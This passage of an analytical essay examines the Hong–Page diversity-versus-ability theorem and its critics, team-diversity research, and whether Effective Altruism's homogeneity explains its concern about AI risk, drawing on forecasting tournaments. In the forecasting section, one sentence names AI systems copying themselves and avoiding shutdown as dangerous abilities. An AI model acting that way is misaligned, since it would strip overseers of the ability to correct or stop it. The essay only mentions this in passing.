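The model is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height that stands for the quality of an answer. A problem solver is a short list of jumps. A solver with the jumps 3, 7 and 10 checks the point three steps ahead and moves there if it is higher. It then does the same with seven steps and ten, and repeats the list until no jump leads to a higher point. In a group, the solvers take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can move higher.

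Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reran the contest on 1,000 random landscapes with heights from 1 to 100. Their pool held 1,320 solvers, one for every ordered set of three different jumps between 1 and 12. A group of the nine best individual solvers reached an average height of 92.53, while a group of nine random solvers reached 94.82. The margin is only about 2%, but the random group won 97.6% of the time. On one landscape, all nine of the best solvers had jumps of 4 and 12, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. According to *The Logic of Diversity*, the intuition is that different solvers get trapped at different local peaks, so each can move on from a point where another has stopped.

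Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the simulation. Its assumptions, which Romaniega sets out in full, are strict:

- Everyone ranks the possible answers in the same way, no two answers tie, and one answer is best.
- No solver ever makes an answer worse, and none gains anything from a second attempt.
- Every solver fails from at least one starting point, but from any answer short of the best, some solver in the pool can find an improvement.
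- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.
- Solvers work in sequence until all are stuck, and the pool contains unlimited copies of each.

Under these conditions, there is a group size at which a random group beats the same number of top performers picked from a larger random sample. A small example from Romaniega shows why. It has four possible answers, with values from 0.25 to 1, and each column shows where a solver ends up from each starting answer.

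| Starting answer | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (0.25) | b | a | b |
| b (0.50) | b | c | b |
| c (0.75) | d | c | c |
| d (1.00) | d | d | d |

Solver 1 does best alone, averaging 0.75 against 0.69 for each of the others. A team of ten copies of Solver 1 still averages 0.75, because every copy stops at b. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d. Even Solvers 2 and 3, the weaker pair, average 0.81, though they never get from a lower answer to d. Adding Solver 3 to Solvers 1 and 2 changes nothing, although it differs from both. Romaniega concludes that the theorem requires someone who can make progress where the others are stuck, and that "diversity" is a misleading name for this.

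### Thompson's criticism and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected to nearly all of this. The theorem was false as printed, because Hong and Page had left out the condition that no two answers tie. With that condition restored, she considers it trivial. Her illustration uses six solvers, one for each face of a die. A group chosen by fifty throws will almost certainly include all six solvers, while the best fifty from 10,000 throws will almost certainly be fifty copies of the top solver. The theorem compares these two groups. By assumption, the six solvers together always find the best answer and the top solver sometimes fails, so it is no surprise that the first group does better. The result also has no bearing on hiring, since employers cannot hire copies of the same applicant.

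Thompson accepted that the simulation works but thought it showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have long exploited. Groups she assembled to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median random group. She added that the measure counts disagreements between lists of numbers, so one could just as well call it hostility and conclude that hostility trumps ability.

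Defenders answered some of these points. According to Grim and colleagues, Page showed in 2015 that the missing condition is easy to add, and Kuehn argued in 2017 that the other objections do little to undermine how political theorists use the result. Grim and colleagues also reject the claim about randomness, because some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. Romaniega was not persuaded, and proved a rival theorem, without clones, in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the models and concluded, more modestly, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

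The most useful later work for EA concerns expertise. On a random landscape, success at one problem does not predict success at the next. Grim and colleagues examined the top nine solvers on 100 landscapes and found each of the twelve possible jumps about equally often, so the "best" solvers were just the luckiest. Real experts have skills that carry over. Someone who can judge the fuel economy of this year's cars, for example, should also be able to judge next year's. Grim and colleagues therefore smoothed the landscapes, so that neighbouring points had similar heights and a solver's success on one landscape predicted success on another. Groups of experts then usually beat the more diverse groups, though the result also depended on how group members worked together and how many methods were available.

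*Doing EA Better* asks for more variety and more subject specialists. The Hong–Page result supports only the first request, while the work on smoother landscapes supports the second. The two requests are compatible, because a disaster researcher would bring EA both a different method and long experience of using it. But the model gives no reason to prefer a novice with an unusual background to a specialist. It is also unclear which landscape existential risk resembles. If each danger is unlike the last, skill will carry over badly and the case for variety is stronger. Evidence from past tasks is only a rough guide here. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes earlier findings that diversity matters more for estimating quantities and ability matters more for difficult technical problems, and EA does both kinds of work.

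The assumption that everyone ranks answers identically also limits where the theorem applies. It fits a team that shares a goal and disagrees about methods, which is close to the arrangement that the argumentative theory of reasoning favours. It does not apply to a dispute between a utilitarian and someone who thinks the utilitarian is maximising the wrong thing. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* uses a different model, without the assumption of identical rankings, and finds that scientists with differing standards can, under certain conditions, reach more satisfying results than scientists who share one standard.

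### Experiments on collective intelligence

Laboratory research gives some support to another of the critics' claims, that social skill often matters more than skill at the task. In 2010, Anita Williams Woolley and colleagues reported two studies of 699 people who worked in groups of two to five on puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, much as individuals do on the parts of an IQ test. The researchers called the common factor in the groups' scores collective intelligence. It correlated only weakly with members' average intelligence (about 0.15), and somewhat more with their average score on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26) and with the proportion of women (0.23). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower.

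Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta challenged this in 2017 with three studies of 312 people. They found that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups, and that neither the number of women nor equal turn-taking had the predicted effect. Halstead had drawn the same conclusion from the paper he cited.

In 2021, Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, published a pooled analysis of 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and again found a general factor. How a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' individual skill did. Groups with more women scored higher, largely because their members were better at reading others. The pooled sample is much larger than Bates and Gupta's, which favours the original finding, although the evidence comes partly from the team that made that finding.

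Even so, these experiments provide little evidence about diversity. If groups improve as the share of women rises, the best group might be all female, which is as uniform as an all-male one. The findings on conversation are more relevant to EA, since a varied group gains little from members who never get to speak. Cremer's account of people keeping quiet for fear of looking slow describes that problem.

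### Diversity in working teams

The largest body of direct evidence comes from Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*. They registered their plan in advance, searched in 13 languages, and combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. They also decided beforehand that a correlation weaker than 0.1 in either direction, on a scale from −1 to 1, was too small to matter.

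| Kind of diversity | Results | Average correlation with performance | Traits most often studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 1,105 | 0.014 | gender, age |
| Job-related | 786 | 0.042 | length of service, job function |
| Cognitive | 747 | 0.020 | level of education, degree subject |

All three averages are positive but tiny. Even the job-related figure corresponds to less than 0.2% of the variation in team performance. The critics' claim that diverse groups do better therefore does not hold as a general law.

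Results vary widely around these averages, however. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of true correlations between diversity and performance lie between about −0.17 and 0.22. They mention two studies of American federal agencies, one linking ethnic diversity to better performance and the other to worse. They suspect that two effects roughly cancel out, because different knowledge gives a team more to work with while different social identities can divide it. Variety in degree subject, job function and nationality had small positive links to performance, whereas variety in age, ethnicity and personal values had no significant link. This pattern fits the idea that the benefit comes from differences in knowledge, but that idea does not easily explain why gender diversity also had a small positive link.

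The figures for research teams are the closest to EA's situation. The correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams, against 0.020 for other teams, and 0.056 for creative and innovative work. These differences are in the direction the critics would expect, but the correlations are all below 0.1. The advantage in research teams came mainly from job-related diversity, not from the kind labelled cognitive.

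Researchers in this field mostly measured diversity by diplomas and degree subjects, because these records are easy to get. Cremer worried about assumptions that people do not know they hold, and two economists with different diplomas may share all of them. The meta-analysis is therefore a better test of the critics' advice to recruit from more disciplines than of their theory of blind spots.

The results also give little support to Halstead, who said that mixing people with different values made work much harder. Variety in personal values had no substantial link to performance in either direction. An earlier meta-analysis by Triana and colleagues, summarised by Wallrich and colleagues, may explain his experience. It found that teams with more varied personalities, values and cultures had somewhat more conflict (a correlation of 0.14) but performed about as well as others. Agreement may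 therefore make work more pleasant without making it much better. However, differences in personal values measured by a workplace survey are very different from a disagreement over whether to stop AI progress.

Brennan's complaint about publication bias is partly right. Wallrich and colleagues found no general sign that journals favoured significant correlations. For demographic diversity, though, they estimated that only about a third of the expected significant negative results had been published, so even the average of 0.014 may be too high. Papers that set out to test diversity also reported stronger links than papers that merely recorded it, so someone who reads only the papers about diversity will get too favourable an impression of its effects.

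This research also doesn't identify the right amount of diversity, which Cremer had asked for. Only 33 of the 534 English-language reports tested for a nonlinear relationship between diversity and performance. Most of those that predicted the shape of the relationship found some support for their prediction, which was usually that a moderate amount of diversity is best. But only one study properly checked whether performance falls at high levels of diversity.

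### From a team to a movement

Some of these findings apply better than others to a movement of thousands. The two formulas for averaging hold at any size. The laboratory experiments apply least well, because strangers who spend an afternoon on puzzles have no careers to protect and no shared reading list. Nearly half of the results gathered by Wallrich and colleagues concern management teams, mostly top management. The link between diversity and performance did not vary systematically with how long a team had existed, so short duration is a weaker objection than it first appears.

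The larger difficulty is that a team is given its task and its performance can usually be judged, whereas EA chooses its own problems and gets almost no results to learn from on existential risk. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups may be a poor choice for complex problems whose answers are hard to prove correct. No study in the meta-analysis measured whether a community noticed, over ten years, that one of its founding assumptions was wrong. The critics care most about that outcome, and a correlation between diversity and quarterly profits is weak evidence about it either way.

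A large group can also have variety between teams without having it within each one. Gomez and Lazer (2019) simulated this in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*. Mixing people of different abilities locally worked best throughout. Grouping people with similar knowledge worked better in the long run, because the clusters preserved their distinct knowledge and kept the whole network varied. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* cites related findings that groups facing complex problems can do better with fewer connections between members, because ideas then spread more slowly.

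These are simulations, with the same weaknesses as Hong and Page's, but they suggest a way to avoid the dispute over hiring. Halstead could keep his like-minded teams if the teams differed from one another in their views and had separate funding. The critics' proposal to break up the big funders would help with that more directly than requiring every organisation to hire a dissenter.

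## Whether homogeneity explains beliefs about AI risk

*Doing EA Better* applies the complaint most pointedly to the belief that AI is the greatest threat to humanity's future. It notes that Open Philanthropy's money for catastrophic risks went mostly to AI and engineered pandemics, and that people throughout EA considered AI the main issue by a wide margin. It argues that this focus is suspiciously convenient, because AI is the danger most likely to interest people who made their fortunes in computing, extinction is one of the few disasters that could hurt the rich, and work on AI risk provides jobs for the philosophers and computer scientists who fill the movement.

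The critics also accuse EA of a double standard about experts. They say members cite Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, when he warns that AI could threaten humanity, but ignore or mock earth scientists of similar standing, such as Tim Lenton and Johan Rockström, who say the same about the climate. Halstead, who has written on climate risk, replied that his view matched that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and nearly all climate economists, and that he saw no reason to prefer Lenton and Rockström to them. The critics answered that economic models fail in the extreme cases that matter here, and that Halstead demanded a degree of confidence about climate catastrophe that nobody in EA demands about AI.

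Several of the critics work on AI risk themselves, and they say in a footnote that they are not trying to dismiss it. They accept that EA's priorities may be correct and that it may be a coincidence that those priorities are convenient. They ask why EA emphasizes AI so much more than anything else, and showing that AI is dangerous would not answer that question. The field gets so little feedback, they argue, that a shared overestimate could last for years.

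Halstead thought the point about donors was wrong. He wrote that most technology billionaires give to other causes, and that many longtermists want AI progress to slow down, which would hurt investors in AI companies. The critics conceded that they had neglected culture. Much of EA's outlook comes from the Bay Area technology world, so members may favour what is popular there without any donor asking them to.

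Halstead is right that a slowdown would cost investors money, but this does not rule out bias. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, an AI company whose founders say they worry about AI risk. Such an investor may do well if people decide that AI is dangerous and that careful companies should build it, but badly if they decide that nobody should build it.

None of this settles whether the belief is true. A volcanologist worries about eruptions partly because of her training, and her salary depends on other people worrying too, but neither fact makes an eruption less likely. But if members of EA would have feared AI whether or not it was dangerous, their agreement is not evidence that it is, and an outsider has to examine the arguments herself. The same applies to sceptics, whose careers and habits of thought can also influence what they believe.

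### The failure to foresee FTX's collapse

Another way to discount EA's view of AI is to point to EA's record. The economist Tyler Cowen did this in *A simple point about existential risk* (2022), published on the blog Marginal Revolution soon after FTX failed. He argued that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund, FTX's charitable fund for long-term causes, had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, although they were as close to it as anyone could be. He therefore doubted their ability to predict existential risk in far more complex and distant systems. He thought many of the real sources of such risk were hubris and human frailty, and he preferred investing in talent and good institutions to fine-tuning predictions.

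*Doing EA Better* quotes this with approval and adds that, as far as its authors knew, nobody in EA had put a probability on FTX collapsing. Halstead called the quoted argument one of the dafter points that a serious person had made about the affair. It uses "existential risk" to mean both the end of humanity and the end of an organisation, and people in EA had spent enormous effort assessing the first and very little assessing the second. The blogger Scott Alexander made the same objection with a parody in which a climatologist's forecasts for 2200 are dismissed as worthless because he failed to predict a mass shooting in his neighbourhood.

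Commenters on the post suggested fairer comparisons. One imagined a climate organisation that built its headquarters on a flood plain and bought no insurance, which would be a good reason to trust it less about the climate. Another imagined a forecaster who warns of a coming "pigeon flu". It would be damning if she had been badly wrong about Covid-19, Ebola and monkeypox. Elementary mistakes in a statistics paper would count against her less, and being bad at video games would hardly matter. The commenter thought missing the danger at FTX was like the statistics mistakes.

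The collapse of FTX seems to be evidence about effective altruists' general competence, especially at managing risk and checking on a benefactor, and some of that competence presumably carries over to other work. It is poor evidence about their judgment on AI, since someone can misjudge a cryptocurrency exchange and still be right about how machine-learning systems will behave.

It is also weak evidence that homogeneity was to blame. Professional investors, including Sequoia Capital and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, lost money they had invested in FTX. The Future Fund had run an open competition for project ideas, and one commenter pointed out that anyone, including Cowen, could have proposed investigating Bankman-Fried's businesses, though apparently nobody did. The critics have a better case when they discuss how the movement treated the warnings it did get. They describe a forum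 comment that gave well-evidenced reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried. Readers voted it down heavily, and its author eventually deleted it.

### Who gives priority to AI

Cowen asked a more useful question in a December 2022 talk at the University of St Andrews, quoted in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023). He wondered why, historically and sociologically, worry about AI had become intertwined with a movement that fights malaria.

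In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss (2025) analysed about 1,850 responses. Around 70% of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about the same share rated global health and poverty that highly. 35% gave AI risk the highest priority rating, compared with 30% for global health and poverty.

If the traits of "Sam" explained the worry about AI, men and white respondents should have rated it clearly higher than others did. Pedersen and Moss tested this with regressions that included age, year of joining, ethnicity, gender, student status and engagement with EA. Engagement was the strongest predictor. Women and non-binary respondents cared more about climate change and mental health than men did, and men wanted slightly more of the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes. But these effects were small beside that of engagement, as Ballan notes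 in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

Earlier survey results also suggest that the movement's homogeneity doesn't explain its concern about AI. Men made up a larger share of respondents in 2014 than they do now, yet global health was clearly the top cause in 2015, and AI has risen steadily since.

Shared ideas explain beliefs about AI risk better than shared demographics do. Respondents who gave AI a high priority were more likely to be longtermists, to accept a high chance of no impact in exchange for a small chance of a very large one, and to think that most future value lies in the experiences of digital minds. They were also more likely to reject the view that EA should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. That fits the critics' complaint about experts, although people who trust their own reasoning may do so on every subject, not just AI.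 The regressions did not include degree subject, which matters more to the critics' case than age or ethnicity.

Highly engaged respondents wanted 38.9% of EA's resources to go to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged. They wanted 29.6% to go to causes that help people alive today, compared with 45.8% among the less engaged. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* had already found that more involved groups favoured longtermist causes, though it warned against overestimating the relationship. In a later round, *EA Survey* (2024) reported that 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause, and 13% gave it only to a near-term one.

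Involvement in EA may persuade people that AI matters. People who already fear AI may also join and become heavily involved because EA is where the jobs and colleagues are, or members who care more about malaria may leave. The critics' account requires that EA either persuades people or filters out dissenters. If people mostly join because they are already worried, the belief produces the similarity, not the reverse. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, asked people whether they would have got involved had EA supported different causes. But answers to hypothetical questions about one's own past are weak evidence, and the survey misses people who have left. Following the same people from before they join until after some of them leave would be a much better test.

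### Forecasters inside and outside EA

People with other backgrounds provide a comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Its 169 participants were either experts on particular dangers or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. According to Longterm Wiki, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

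Months of discussion barely changed either side's views. The strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, where forecasts could soon be checked. The critics would predict roughly this pattern for a subject with so little feedback.

AI researchers at large also take the risk seriously. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

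The institute then tried a closer debate in April and May 2023, which *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, which were questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. In the study, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answers.

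| Question | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

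The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, only partly because of argument. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The best crux was whether evaluators would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but learning the answer would, on average, remove only about 5% of the disagreement.

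Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both groups said they would change their estimates a good deal if their peers did. The researchers thought this was mostly reasonable, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence, but it could also keep a like-minded group wrong.

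The 20% figure is not an independent check on EA, because staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in EA referred the concerned participants. The sceptics were not representative of people in general either, since nine of them were superforecasters, who share a method and a professional reputation.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities the two groups gave to four milestones that AI systems later reached.

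| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The observed score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| The observed score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters much more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters had assigned a 9.7% probability to the outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6% for the experts. This counts against the view that people close to the field exaggerate what AI can do.

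Across the full set of questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Experts also expected more progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, but were less accurate there. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. So part of the experts' success on AI may reflect a general optimism about technology in their own fields. Some later forecasts have instead overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses predictions that AI would score about 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, when the best scores ended nearer 80%.

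Predicting a test score is different from predicting a catastrophe, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Some superforecasters thought catastrophe unlikely partly because they believed the world changes slowly. The superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress weaken that reason, but they don't show that the concerned group's 20% estimate is right.

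*Introducing LEAP* describes a panel in which the institute now questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. In the first results, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast those effects would come. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to very rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. A forum member objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* survey (2025) that the question's wording did not support reading the answers as probabilities, and the institute corrected its report. In 2026 the panel again forecast AI's impact by 2040, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and also forecast the risk of catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Unlike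 a single survey, the panel can show whether outsiders are moving towards EA's view as AI improves.

### Two of the critics' claims against later events

*Doing EA Better* makes two claims about AI that later events bear on. One is that an "Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence", working by consensus like the IPCC, would be very unlikely to take a position nearly as extreme as that of most prominent members of EA. Toby Ord, for instance, had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten.

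The nearest thing to such a panel is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 governments support. Its first edition, in January 2025, included loss of human control among the risks of advanced AI but did not estimate its probability. It reported that some experts considered this outcome implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The second edition, in February 2026, again covered the risk and reported continuing disagreement. The United Nations General Assembly also created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with instructions to assess the evidence without prescribing policy.

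The critics were therefore right that such a body would not adopt a figure like Ord's. But the report leaves the probability open, which does not support the sceptics either, and it treats the danger as far more serious than many people would have expected in January 2023. The report is not wholly independent evidence, because EA's funders have paid for much of the AI safety research that any such report must review.

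The critics also wrote that there was little to no support in EA for bans on projects to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental tasks. They took this as a sign of deference to Silicon Valley, though they acknowledged in a footnote that the reluctance to slow AI down had recently begun to change. Two months later the Future of Life Institute, an existential risk group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy by the time the critics wrote, has since campaigned for an international halt.

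The claim therefore went out of date within months as a description of people who worry about AI, though it may have held up better for EA's largest funders. Open letters require little commitment, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received that money before it took up the campaign. Comparing grants to groups seeking a ban with grants for technical research would be a fairer test.

Public statements like these also show that people can agree about a danger while disagreeing about its size. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined Bengio and hundreds of others in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement included no probability, and some of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate could have signed it too, since one of them said that even a 1% risk was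 high.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* distinguishes between belief and plausibility. CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University that has itself received close to $100 million from Open Philanthropy. Suppose a die has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. A person might reasonably put her belief that she will roll a star at one in six, because she knows of only one, and the plausibility at four in six, because up to four sides could have one. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from this kind of ignorance rather than from chance.

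Many people outside EA now accept that an AI catastrophe is plausible. That alone doesn't support EA's ranking of AI above pandemics or climate change, which also depends partly on how probable the catastrophe is. The two groups in the 2023 debate still differed on that probability by a factor of more than 150.
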